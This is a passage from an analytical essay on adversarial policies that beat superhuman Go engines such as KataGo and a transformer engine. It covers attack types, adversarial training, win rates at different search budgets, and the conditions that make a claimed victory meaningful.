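| Gift attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | several attempts, all failed |
| First new cyclic attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | won after more than 20 attempts |
| Second new cyclic attack, with a larger ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | won on the third attempt |
| Cyclic attack | Tseng and colleagues' transformer engine | 65,536 | won, the easiest of the four attacks to carry out |

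In the gift attack, the engine gives away two stones for no good reason and brings a dead group back to life. Pelrine could set up the right position at every budget, but KataGo stopped giving the stones away when it searched more. He and his colleagues suggest that the engine has to search the area enough to favor the gift, but not enough to reach its consequences. A program with access to the network can make this happen at 512 visits, but a person apparently can't.

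The successful game at 512 visits needed an extra deception. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how Pelrine made his last threat against the ring also threaten a valuable group of stones attached to it. KataGo let him capture those stones and would still have been ahead if the ring had survived. It then had one more chance to save the ring but played elsewhere. The threat would have been a natural move even for a player who wasn't trying to capture the ring, which may be why KataGo didn't look further. With 4,096 visits, KataGo also chose the wrong move at the critical point.

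These games show that a human can still beat a superhuman network after it has trained against the attack, but not that he can do so regularly. He won once in more than 20 attempts, a win rate below 5 percent, and a reader who saw only the winning game would overestimate how often he wins.

### Were the conditions fair?

The engines' budget of 100,000 visits per move is more than 400 times what the 2022 network needs to beat the top human 90 percent of the time. It is also realistic, since a high-end home computer would take a little over half a minute per move, a normal pace for a serious game.

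Pelrine's preparation is more controversial. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* pointed out that FAR AI's program had played over a million games against KataGo to find the plan. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares this to beating Magnus Carlsen at chess by memorising a computer's refutation of one of his favourite openings, and argues that the player would still get credit for the win. A commenter replied that if someone could query a simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a flaw, it would be "pretty borderline" whether that person had really beaten him.

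The post's author answered that a person can't memorise the whole tree of winning moves, so the player must learn a general idea from the computer and apply it to new positions, as with any lesson from a human coach. This is convincing for Pelrine's games, because he used the plan against different engines, with and without handicaps, and had to solve new problems each time.

The comparison with Carlsen is also weaker because he would stop playing the opening after losing to it once or twice, whereas JBXKata005 lost 14 games to much the same plan. Those games therefore measure how reliably Pelrine could use one discovery against an opponent that couldn't adapt to it. A human professional who could study the first loss would probably not have lost the next 13 in the same way.

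### Is an engine that people can beat still superhuman?

Many readers concluded from Pelrine's games that there are no superhuman Go engines, which is also the claim in the post's title. This follows if "superhuman" means that no human can reliably beat the engine, and if strong amateurs can reliably beat the best engines.

Gleave and colleagues use "superhuman" differently. In their view, an engine can surpass top professionals "in the common case" and still do worse than an amateur in certain situations. Wu's comments on the post support this distinction. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, and that a notable case occurs in top professional play only every few years. A weakness that rare has almost no effect on results against opponents who don't know about it.

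The argument against superhuman engines also depends on how reliable the human wins are. The best record, 14 wins in 15 games, came against a bot whose search budget is unknown, and the wins at 100,000 visits were reported without a count of attempts. Pelrine sometimes needed many tries to beat the December 2023 network. There is very strong evidence that people can beat the best engines, but much weaker evidence that they can do so reliably at a known superhuman budget.

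Defining "superhuman" by results against ordinary opponents has its own problem, because what counts as ordinary can change. If every professional learned the cyclic attack and used it whenever they met an unpatched KataGo, the engine's results would collapse even though its network and search had not changed. Anyone who calls an engine superhuman therefore needs to specify what its opponents know, as well as how much it searches.

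The stricter definition is less useful for judging attacks because under it, nobody could reliably beat a superhuman engine, since doing so would prove that the engine wasn't superhuman. If ordinary games set the standard, Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits counts as a win over a superhuman player. The wins over JBXKata005 probably count too, but this can't be confirmed without knowing its settings.

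## Attacks on KataGo networks trained to resist them

Rings of stones had rarely appeared in the training of most networks attacked earlier. After the cyclic attack became known, KataGo's developers trained networks to resist it, as did Tseng and colleagues, but new adversaries beat those networks too. Several of the new adversaries win about nine games in ten against a victim with 512 visits, which is enough for superhuman play. At 4,096 visits, some of them lose almost every game, while others still win more than half.

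### How the networks trained

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's public training run began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. Wang and colleagues report that David Wu picked the positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Go players later found other ring positions, and the share of games starting from such positions rose to a few tenths of a percent. The share stayed small so that KataGo would not get worse at ordinary Go.

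Tseng and colleagues cared more about robustness and accepted a small loss of ordinary strength. They started from the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until its results stopped improving, with 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it. Over the nine rounds, training the adversary took 5,114 V100 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the victim. The final victim has an estimated rating of 5,017 at 4,096 visits, 107 points below the 2022 network.

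Both kinds of training protected the networks against attacks they had already faced. The original cyclic adversary had won all 50 games against the last KataGo network from before the change, with the victim using 200 visits. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project website, a network from May 2023 beat the same adversary in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games without searching, and in all 400 games with 1,600 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR AI's summary of the later research, reports that over the nine rounds each victim learned to resist every earlier adversary, including the original one, but not adversaries it had never played.

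### A new ring against the May 2023 network

Wang and colleagues trained the original adversary further against the May 2023 network and a slightly earlier one, with budgets that rose to 2,048 visits. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5 percent) at 100,000. Because only 40 games were played at 100,000 visits, the true win rate there could be anywhere from 7 to 33 percent.

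The adversary still won by capturing a ring, but it now built the ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. It had also become more specialised. Against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, its win rate fell from 97.3 percent to 56 percent.

Wu gave a likely reason in the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Ring positions differ in the ring's size, whether the group inside can live, how many liberties each group has, and many other ways, which combine into an enormous number of situations. Self-play explores ordinary fights fairly well but rarely produces rings, so a network keeps many separate flaws. In Wu's view, an adversary probably finds one or two of them and then has little incentive to find more.

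The nine rounds fit this account. The first-round adversary kept a small living group inside the ring, the second-round adversary built a very large group there, and the ninth-round adversary settled on a diamond of four stones. Tseng and colleagues say a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the victims had to learn each variant separately.

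### Attacks that fade with more search

The first three of Tseng and colleagues' attacks work well at 512 visits and poorly at higher budgets.

| Attack | Victim | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | weak; falls sharply beyond 1,024 visits |
| Atari | final victim of the nine rounds | 81% | 4% |
| Stall | final victim of the nine rounds | 91% | 5% |

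The gift attack is the only one of their attacks that doesn't use a ring. It depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. The natural reply would be to capture one stone in return, but this would repeat an earlier position, so KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary then uses the extra move to save a group that should have died.

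KataGo had trained with this superko rule, and the network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. His best guess is that the same shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, where it is harmless, and that the network doesn't easily learn the rare exception.

The atari adversary is named for the many stones it leaves in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It gets the victim to build a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap, and it is normally reliable because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to split a joint, and the victim connects it. This fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary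 captures the whole ring on the next move. The victim could have captured one of the adversary's stones in atari instead of connecting.

The stall adversary also captures a ring, but passes on its first few turns. When it plays Black, the victim could also pass and win at once by komi. KataGo's default setting *conservativePass* prevents this. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project website, reports that turning the setting off defeats the adversary. The researchers expect that training with the setting off would have produced a different attack. Still, the 91 percent win rate depends on this setting as well as the search budget.

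All three adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than their victims' 512. The extra search helps, but it can't be the main reason they win. When Tseng and colleagues cut the adversaries to 64 visits, the three still won between 55 and 91 percent of their games against victims with 512. With no search, they won between 13 and 29 percent.

These wins were also against superhuman victims. If the two victims gain strength from search about as fast as the 2022 network does, the December 2023 network would be rated about 4,670 at 512 visits and the final victim of the nine rounds about 4,400. Both ratings are more than 500 points above that of the top human of 2022.

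However, the engine's owner can prevent most of the atari and stall adversaries' wins by adding a little search time. On a graphics card that runs 200 visits a second, 512 visits take less than 3 seconds and 4,096 take about 20. Many players would accept that wait in a serious game.

### Attacks that last

Three of the other adversaries still win often at 65,536 visits. The table also includes the adversary that Wang and colleagues retrained against the May 2023 network.

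| Attack | Victim | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained cyclic | KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | not given; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Ninth-round | final victim of the nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

The continuous adversary is named for its training, in which Tseng and colleagues started with the retrained cyclic adversary and kept replacing its victim with newer KataGo networks over several months. The continuous adversary almost always builds the same shape inside the ring, whereas the original adversary's shapes varied more. The team suspects that KataGo's training on rings had left fewer ways to attack it, so the adversary had to be more exact.

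In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift and continuous attacks to the training set. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the big adversary against the May 2024 network. The big adversary also started from the retrained cyclic adversary, needed only 293 more GPU-days of training, and won by making a larger, more elongated ring.

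At 4,096 visits, the best published win rate against KataGo's own ring-trained networks rose from 47 percent in May 2023 to 65 percent in December and 75 percent in May 2024. The attackers also improved over this period, so the rise doesn't show that the training made KataGo more vulnerable. At 65,536 visits, the big adversary wins 56 percent of games against its own target and 35 percent against the December 2023 network.

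The training did make attacks less effective against large search budgets. The original adversary won 72 percent of its games against the 2022 network, which lacked this training, at ten million visits. No published attack on a ring-trained KataGo network has matched that win rate, even at 65,536 visits.

### A win rate at 512 visits and the rest of the curve

The stall adversary beats a superhuman Go engine in 91 percent of games, and Tseng and colleagues give a similar win rate, 90 percent, for the ninth-round adversary against the same victim. They don't state the victim's search budget for the 90 percent figure, but it is probably 512 visits, the most that the adversary faced in training. When the victim uses 4,096 visits, the win rates are much further apart, at 5 percent for the stall adversary and 59 percent for the ninth-round adversary.

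The difference is even clearer in odds. When the victim's search budget rises eightfold, from 512 to 4,096 visits, the stall adversary's odds of winning fall by a factor of about 190, from about 10 to 1 in its favour to 19 to 1 against. The ninth-round adversary's odds fall by a factor of about 6 over the same range, assuming its 90 percent win rate was measured at 512 visits. They only halve over the next sixteenfold increase, to 65,536 visits.

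A second pair of attacks targets KataGo's December 2023 network. The gift adversary wins 91 percent of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues report the same win rate for the continuous adversary, again without stating the search budget, which was probably also 512 visits. The continuous adversary still wins 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits, where the gift attack largely stops working.

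The introduction to their paper gives win rates of 92, 90 and 81 percent against defended networks without stating the number of visits, though it notes that the 81 percent attack becomes less effective with more search. *Beyond the Board*, the summary, gives a 42 percent win rate for the ninth-round attack at "a very superhuman 65,536 visits". Both figures for this attack are correct, but someone who read only the introduction would see a win rate more than twice as high as someone who read only the summary.

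Quoting only the high-budget result would also mislead. KataGo's sample configuration allows 500 visits, so a user who keeps it is almost as vulnerable to the stall attack as to the ninth-round attack. A win rate at one superhuman budget shows that an attack can beat a superhuman victim, but testing whether more search would stop the attack requires a second measurement at a much higher budget.

### Why the gift attack fades and most rings don't

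Wu describes the gift attack as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The policy network gives the wrong moves high priors and the value network misjudges the result, but a search a few moves deeper reaches a position where the damage is obvious. The adversary can't make the trap deeper, because the number of moves between the gift and the rescue of the dead group is small and fixed.

A ring can be much harder for the search, since the victim's last chance to save it may come many moves before the capture. *Positional adversarial training* describes a game against the continuous adversary at 65,536 visits in which KataGo missed its last chance at move 210 and lost the ring at move 217. In the atari adversary's published game, the victim made its fatal mistake at move 222 and lost the ring at move 223. A search can find that mistake by looking one reply ahead, which may explain why the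 atari attack fades even though it uses a ring.

The stall attack doesn't fit this explanation so easily. In its published game, the victim could still have saved the ring at move 232, and the adversary waited until move 341 to capture it. The ring was lost long before the capture, so the delay makes the trap look deeper than it was. One game can't settle the question, but it shows that an attack's type and a long delay before the capture don't reliably indicate how the attack will fare against more search.

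### Why nobody could predict which attacks would last

Tseng and colleagues write that all six of these adversaries trained only against victims with up to 512 visits, but their appendix shows higher budgets for two. The big adversary trained against victims with up to 1,024 visits, and the continuous adversary spent one stage at 1,024 before the team moved it back to 256. The adversaries that succeeded at 4,096 or 65,536 visits had all trained at much lower budgets.

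The team suggests several possible causes, including the total amount of training, the adversary's starting point and its curriculum. A finer curriculum includes intermediate versions of the victim, so the difficulty increases more gradually for the adversary. The table compares the six adversaries. The training totals include the compute spent on the adversary each one started from.

| Attack | Starting point | Intermediate victims | Total GPU-days | Still strong at 4,096 visits |
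|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | early adversary that didn't use rings | no | 1,865 | no |
| Atari | early adversary that didn't use rings | no | 1,401 | no |
| Stall | original cyclic adversary | no | 2,434 | no |
| Big | retrained cyclic adversary | no | 3,671 | yes |
| Continuous | retrained cyclic adversary | yes | 4,476 | yes |
| Ninth-round | eighth-round adversary | yes | 7,337 | yes |

The two groups do not overlap in total training, but the big adversary inherited most of its total from the network it started from. The gift adversary received almost six times as much additional training (1,697 GPU-days versus 293) and still failed at high victim search budgets. This suggests that what an adversary has already learned matters more than how much it trains against its final victim.

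Tseng and colleagues think that training may avoid fragile tricks if it starts from an adversary that already beats a strong, searching victim. The stall adversary is the main evidence against this idea. Its starting point beat the 2022 network at ten million visits, so the team expected it to produce a stronger attack than the atari adversary had, and was surprised when it failed.

The stall and big adversaries both had late starting points and coarse curricula, so neither factor explains why only the big one lasts. The big adversary's starting point had already beaten a network trained on rings, while the stall adversary's had not, which could explain the difference. But the two also faced different victims, and each was trained only once, so chance could be responsible.

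Progress during training is also a poor guide to how strong an adversary will become. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high victim search budgets. The atari adversary improved steadily and then levelled off. Tseng and colleagues say its training curve would look the same whether it had reached its limit or was about to make a similar jump.

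Wang and colleagues estimated, by what they call "rough eyeballing", that a win rate above 90 percent against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days. A further 293 GPU-days of training later gave the same adversary a 75 percent win rate against the May 2024 network, which had trained on rings for longer. The targets and training settings differ, so the later result doesn't refute the estimate, but nobody could have inferred that result from the earlier trend.

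For the same reason, a failed attack is weak evidence that a victim is safe. The ninth-round adversary beat every victim in the series, even at 4,096 visits, but the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight had done badly whenever their victims had 16 or more visits. Anyone who tested those victims only against the adversaries trained to beat them might have concluded that the defence had worked.

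### No published attacks after May 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest KataGo network with a published attack. Tseng and colleagues did not use the stronger 28-block network from the same month because their modified software needed more engineering to run it.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), includes a later test with games by the original cyclic adversary. Ju and colleagues trained two 10-block networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and the other mixing convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network reduced what Ju and colleagues call the attack probability from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. The result is promising for the design, but it comes from recorded games of an old attack. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network,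 and every defended network that Tseng and colleagues attacked had also resisted the original adversary.

No published study has trained an adversary against the 28-block and 40-block networks that KataGo's public run added in spring 2026. If the run has kept using ring positions, these networks have had about two more years of training on them than the May 2024 network. They may be much harder to exploit, but resisting older attacks would not be enough to show this, because KataGo's ring-trained networks of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 all lost to newly trained adversaries.

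No published attack targets KataGo's transformer networks either, although people already use them. The Go analysis service AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that it had switched to the strongest one. The only transformer Go engine with a published attack is the one that Tseng and colleagues trained themselves.

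## A transformer Go engine that needs 32,768 visits to reach top-human level

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine from scratch to find out why so many engines misjudge rings. The engines known to have this weakness all use convolutional networks, although for the closed-source ones this is only probable. Each layer of a convolutional network calculates its output for a point from nearby points, so information about a large group has to pass through many layers. David Wu had suggested that such networks learn a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, and that it fails on larger groups. A network that can compare distant parts of the board directly might not have this problem.

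The new engine uses a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. It divides the board into patches of 2×2 points, and each of its 16 layers can pass information between any two patches. The engine uses KataGo's inputs, output layers and search. Its network has 29 million parameters, about the same size as KataGo's December 2023 network.

In his Go Magic interview, Wu says that one of his first improvements to KataGo's convolutional networks was to let them gather information from the whole board within a single layer. The convolutional and transformer designs therefore differ less than their names suggest, although the transformer does this much more flexibly.

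### How the engine trained

The engine learned only from games against itself. Tseng and colleagues began with a 4-layer network and moved to 8 and then 16 layers as progress slowed, starting each larger network on games the smaller ones had played. They raised the search budget in training from 600 visits to 1,000 and then 2,000.

Training the transformer engine took 1,247 V100 GPU-days. Its developers estimate that it would have taken 563 if they had not run the network at a higher numerical precision than it needed. KataGo's December 2023 network took about 33,500 GPU-days, 60 times that estimate.

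Limited training explains part of the engine's weakness. When the team trained another 16-layer transformer on games by KataGo's stronger networks, it was about 277 Elo points stronger at 300 visits. The design probably matters too, since a small convolutional network the team trained for comparison was slightly stronger than the 8-layer transformer, despite having a fifth of the parameters and far less training.

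### The same visit count on different networks

Tseng and colleagues estimated the engine's strength by playing it against four older KataGo networks at various search budgets. With 32,768 visits, it was 1,125 points stronger than the 2022 KataGo network without search, which gives it a rating of 3863. The highest human rating on record at the time was 3877.

The table compares this engine with two KataGo networks. Asterisks mark ratings interpolated or extrapolated from the published ones.

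| Engine | Visits per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 32,768 | 3863 |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 3974 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 64 | 3951 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 64 | 3780* |
| KataGo, 2022 | 32,768 | 5570* |

At 32,768 visits, the transformer is about as strong as the best human, while the 2022 KataGo network is about 1,700 Elo points stronger. The Elo formula predicts that the transformer would win roughly one game in 18,000 against KataGo. A reported win against "a Go engine with 32,768 visits" could therefore refer to either network.

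The transformer's budget of 32,768 visits is 512 times the 64 visits at which KataGo's December 2023 network becomes superhuman. This ratio understates the difference, because KataGo is the stronger player at those budgets. The transformer gains 111 rating points when its budget doubles to 65,536 visits, so it would need about 57,000 visits, nearly 900 times KataGo's 64, to match KataGo's rating of 3951.

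### What three professional games can show

Unlike the KataGo networks in the attack papers, this engine played professionals, using 65,536 visits and 64 search threads. At a loss of 2 points per extra thread, its rating falls to 3848. It was therefore about as strong in those games as it is with 32,768 visits and a single thread.

The same version played 1,000 ranked games on KGS, where it peaked at 9th place. Most games were against humans, and the engine usually gave them a handicap of one to six stones. Strong professionals rarely play on KGS, so Tseng and colleagues conclude only that the engine is much stronger than many strong amateurs.

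Two paid professionals then played the transformer. Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, had 90 minutes plus overtime and lost by 12 points. Ryan Li, a 4-dan, played two games with 5 minutes plus overtime. He won the first after the transformer misplayed the flying dagger, a complicated opening that KataGo had needed extra training to handle and that the transformer had not been specially trained on. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the second game and lost by 4 points, although he was ahead several times during the game, according to the commentary in *Adversarial policies in Go*.

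Two wins in three games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 9 to 99 percent, so the engine could be anywhere from 390 Elo points weaker than these opponents to 830 points stronger. Tseng and colleagues don't give the professionals' ratings, so even an exact win rate wouldn't place the engine precisely on the human scale.

The loss to Li is some evidence that 3848 is too high. If Li were rated 3000, about the level of Europe's top professional in 2022, an engine at 3848 should lose to him about once in 130 games. Professionals also study the flying dagger as a normal opening, so losing to it counts against the engine's ordinary strength in a way that losing a ring doesn't. Without the agreement, Li could have played the flying dagger again. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that weaknesses like this might lower the rating, but they still consider the engine a strong professional-level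 player.

The estimate of the transformer's rating depends mainly on the games against KataGo, so it is also affected by the uncertainty in the 2022 network's rating. Using the lower estimate for ELF OpenGo would reduce the transformer's rating at 65,536 visits from 3974 to 3851, just below the human record. "Top-human level" is a reasonable description, but the evidence for "superhuman" is much weaker than it is for KataGo at a few hundred visits.

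### Two attacks on the transformer

The original cyclic adversary, trained against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Both the adversary and the search budget changed between these results, so they aren't points on the same win-rate curve.

Only the 78 percent result is relevant to whether the attack can beat a top-human player. At 512 visits, the transformer is far weaker than KataGo's 2022 network, which has a rating of 4,500. Going from 32,768 visits to 512 takes six halvings. If each halving lowers the transformer's rating by 111 to 240 points, the range seen for the transformer and the 2022 network, its rating at 512 visits is between about 2,400 and 3,200. Even at the top of that range, it would win only about one game in 40 against the best human of 2022.

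The 2.5 percent is still useful evidence about the cause of the weakness. The original adversary loses to amateurs, so it can't be winning through general skill. The project website lists wins by margins of 86.5 to 130.5 points.

At 65,536 visits, the transformer's rating of 3974 implies an expected score of 64 percent against a human at the record rating. The adversary's 78 percent win rate is therefore high, but its opponent was probably about as good as the best human, with a much smaller advantage over humans than KataGo had in the main attacks. The adversary had trained against the transformer running at no more than 2,048 visits, 1/32 of the transformer's budget in these games. Tseng and colleagues had kept the training budgets low partly because raising them reduced the adversary's win rate only slightly.

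The attack took a lot of compute for such a lightly trained victim. The further training took 409 GPU-days, or 73 percent of the compute used to train the engine. Including the original adversary's training, the total was 4.7 times the engine's training compute. Someone with that much compute could probably have trained a stronger engine and beaten the transformer by ordinary play, so the argument that the pass attack needed little compute doesn't apply to this attack.

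The way the adversary wins is better evidence of a specific weakness. In one game, the adversary began claiming the centre at move 17, and the transformer completed a ring around the adversary's stones at move 248. The transformer captured the stones inside the ring at move 255, which would normally make the ring safe. The adversary then placed new stones in the space, and by move 283 the ring could not be saved. The adversary captured it at move 335.

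Kellin Pelrine's win over the 64-thread version supports the same explanation. He kept plenty of liberties for the groups around the ring, so the engine could escape only if it detected the danger early.

### Convolution isn't necessary for the weakness

These results show that transformers can have trouble with rings, as convolutional networks do. The transformer might still have been too shallow to analyse a large group, but two tests on smaller boards make this less likely. The adversary also beat it on 13×13 boards, where a ring has less room. On an 11×11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a ring position that Black was winning. The transformer with 512 visits estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent on average over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent.

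More search corrected the evaluation of the original 11×11 ring position, and with 2,048 visits the transformer gave White a 6.5 percent chance of winning. This position is a much easier test than a full game, where an adversary can choose a deeper trap and a larger board.

The weakness also appeared early in the transformer's training, and the engine lost more often to the original adversary as it became stronger. The small convolutional network developed the same weakness at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more resistant at a given strength. The convolutional network was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on details of the transformer's design.

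Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an engine that plays only itself may never explore positions it misjudges. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives a related explanation that does not depend on convolution. Players use rules of thumb to decide whether an enclosed point protects a group, and these can fail when the group loops back on itself. Humans can learn the exception from a few examples, but he thinks a network needs many more.

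### A hybrid network trained on human games

Self-play doesn't seem necessary for this failure either, since a convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games also misjudged rings badly. Human games rarely contain large rings whose safety is in doubt, so a lack of examples could explain why networks trained either way fail.

They mainly studied the mixed network, which they call ResTNet. They tested how well each network predicted who would finally own the stones in a ring. The correct answers were 1 for Black and −1 for White, so a network that always predicted 0 would have a mean squared error of 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, so its predictions were often confident and wrong. ResTNet's error was 1.07. That could mean its predictions were usually near 0, or that about three-quarters were confident and right and the rest were confident and wrong.

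The second possibility fits the games against the original cyclic adversary better, because the attack succeeded against ResTNet in only about 24 percent of them. Ju and colleagues played 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The adversary didn't have to get either network to form a ring, so the attack rates aren't win rates for complete games.

These results also provide little evidence about play against a top human. Ju and colleagues measured the two networks' ordinary strength against small KataGo networks with 5 seconds per move. ResTNet won 60.9 percent of its games, and the convolutional network won 53.6 percent. The conference paper gives no search budget for the ring games and no human rating for either network.

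A visit count also doesn't measure computing time. In the paper's experiments on 9×9 boards, a pure transformer took 8.1 milliseconds to evaluate a position, while a convolutional network with the same number of blocks took 3.1, so equal visits would have given the transformer more than twice as much computing time. With 2 seconds per move, the transformer won 39.85 percent of games against a set of KataGo networks and the convolutional network won 54.6 percent. A hybrid, which took 4.6 milliseconds per position, won 60.8 percent.

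### KataGo's transformers in 2026

KataGo's newer transformers are much better at Go than Tseng and colleagues' transformer, so their results don't show that transformers in general are bad at the game. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official KataGo release to support transformers. KataGo's website describes the new networks as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". AI Sensei also reports significantly stronger analysis at the same number of playouts and essentially the same speed.

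At the time of the release, KataGo's public run had not yet switched to transformers for self-play, so the first transformer networks probably learned mostly from games by convolutional networks. Those games may have included the ring positions added since 2022. Training on ring positions and on games by much stronger players would give the transformer networks advantages that Tseng and colleagues' engine lacked.

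These networks have no published attack and no published rating on the human scale. If they are stronger per visit than the December 2023 network, they become superhuman below 64 visits, whereas Tseng and colleagues' transformer needs about 36,000 to pass the human record. An attack on one of these networks at 512 visits would then target a superhuman player, although the earlier transformer is well below the best humans at that budget.

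## Which playing conditions make a claimed victory meaningful

The attack papers and the arguments about them suggest six conditions that might show whether a win is meaningful, which a visit count alone can't do. A win can meet some of these conditions and fail others, and which ones matter depends on what the winner claims.

### The victim is superhuman at the budget it used

A claim to have beaten a superhuman player is true only if the exact network that lost, at the exact search budget it had in the reported games, has a higher rating than the best human, based on ordinary games. Without this condition, a win over KataGo's policy network alone gets credited as a win over KataGo with search.

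The rating is only an estimate, and the threshold depends on the standard, but most cases are far enough from the threshold that this doesn't matter. The cyclic attack at 4,096 visits and above, Kellin Pelrine's wins at 100,000, and the attacks on ring-trained networks at 512 or more all meet it. The pass attack does not, and neither does adding stones to the board of a KataGo with 50 simulations. The AlphaZero replica with 800 simulations could be on either side, and the transformer with 65,536 visits is barely above the threshold.

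A more serious problem is that the condition ignores how the adversary won, so a stronger engine playing ordinary Go would pass too.

### People use the engine at that budget

This condition requires the victim to have a search budget that people use when running the engine for games or analysis, so that a win shows a risk users face. At other budgets, a win may depend on a setting that only the attackers chose.

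But search budgets vary widely. Two recent papers on language models that play Go use KataGo as a reference. *TsuGO* (2026), a study of life-and-death problems, gives KataGo 200 visits per problem. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) gives it 1,000 visits per query for the final check of each test position. The table lists these alongside other budgets in use.

| Use | Visits per move |
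|---|---|
| KataGo bots without search on the KGS server, 2022 | 1 |
| Reference for Go problems in *TsuGO* | 200 |
| KataGo's sample configuration | 500 |
| Final checks in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* | 1,000 |
| ELF OpenGo against professionals | 80,000 |
| AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero | about 960,000 |
| Typical tournaments between programs | about 10 million |

The last figure follows from Wang and colleagues' remark that a billion visits is about two orders of magnitude more than such tournaments use.

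With a range this wide, almost every attack meets the condition. The pass attack meets it because of the KGS bots, and the attack with added stones meets it because someone ran a KataGo bot with 50 playouts on the Online Go Server. The transformer qualifies because it used 65,536 visits in its games against professionals. The AlphaZero replica fails most clearly, because it never played in public and the original AlphaZero had about 1,200 times as much search as the replica in its match against AlphaGo Zero.

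A condition on the victim's search budget becomes useful once the claim names a particular use of the engine. "This attack beats KataGo at its sample settings" and "this attack beats KataGo at tournament settings" are both clear claims, and the first can easily be true of an attack when the second is not.

### The victim computes at least as much as the adversary

A player who reads much further ahead than the opponent may win without exploiting anything. The victim should therefore do at least as much computation on each move as the adversary.

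Visits are a poor way to check this, because the two sides' networks differ greatly in size and the adversary runs both of them. Wang and colleagues measured 33.4 billion arithmetic operations for each evaluation by a network of the 2022 victim's size, against 0.7 billion for the adversary's. Tseng and colleagues say that roughly half of the adversary's 600 visits call the victim's network, to predict its replies, and the other half call the adversary's own. The adversary's cost per move is then

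300 × 33.4 billion + 300 × 0.7 billion = 10,230 billion operations

Dividing by 33.4 billion gives about 306, so the adversary uses more compute than the victim until the victim has roughly 300 visits. This estimate combines figures from the two papers, neither of which makes the comparison.

| Victim visits | Victim's operations per move, in billions | Victim's computation relative to the adversary's |
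|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 33 | 1/306 |
| 64 | 2,138 | about 1/5 |
| 306 | 10,220 | equal |
| 512 | 17,101 | 1.7 times |
| 4,096 | 136,806 | 13 times |
| 10,000,000 | 334 million | about 33,000 times |

Caching makes the break-even point less certain. KataGo stores its evaluations and reuses them when it returns to a position it searched on an earlier turn, or when two sequences of moves lead to the same position. David Wu told Wang and colleagues that this typically saves 20 to 50 percent of the computation in a search. The break-even point would stay at 306 visits if the cache saved both sides the same share of work, but would rise to somewhere between 380 and 610 if it saved only the victim's.

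At budgets between about 77 and 306 visits, the 2022 network can thus be superhuman and still compute less than its adversary. In the gift, atari and stall attacks at 512 visits, the two sides compute similar amounts, and caching could determine which computes more. In the cyclic attack at 4,096 visits, the victim computes much more than the adversary. In the pass attack against a victim without search, the adversary computes about 300 times as much as the victim. Even if KataGo averages its policy over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which it can do without searching, the adversary computes almost 40 times as much.

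An adversary that fully simulates the victim's search fails the fairness condition at every budget, since on each move it runs hundreds of searches as large as the victim's own. The older cyclic adversary used this method to win every game at up to 128 visits. But an adversary that only partially simulates the search can meet the condition. Wang and colleagues calculate that simulating 100 visits for a victim that uses a million visits would add about 60,000 visits per move, or 6 percent of the victim's budget.

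Counting operations makes little sense for a human player. But Pelrine can't have examined close to 100,000 positions per move, so his wins against an engine with that search budget meet the fairness condition in spirit.

Failing this condition is weak evidence against an exploit. About 98 percent of the adversary's computation goes into running the victim's network, so it is mostly used to predict the victim's moves, and extra computation doesn't seem to help much. When Wang and colleagues held the victim at 4,096 visits and varied the cyclic adversary's budget, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and a larger budget may have made it worse. The gift, atari and stall adversaries still won most of their games against a victim using 512 visits after Tseng and colleagues cut the adversaries' search to 64 visits. By the same arithmetic, the victim was then doing about 16 times as much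 computation as the adversary.

### Computation before the game

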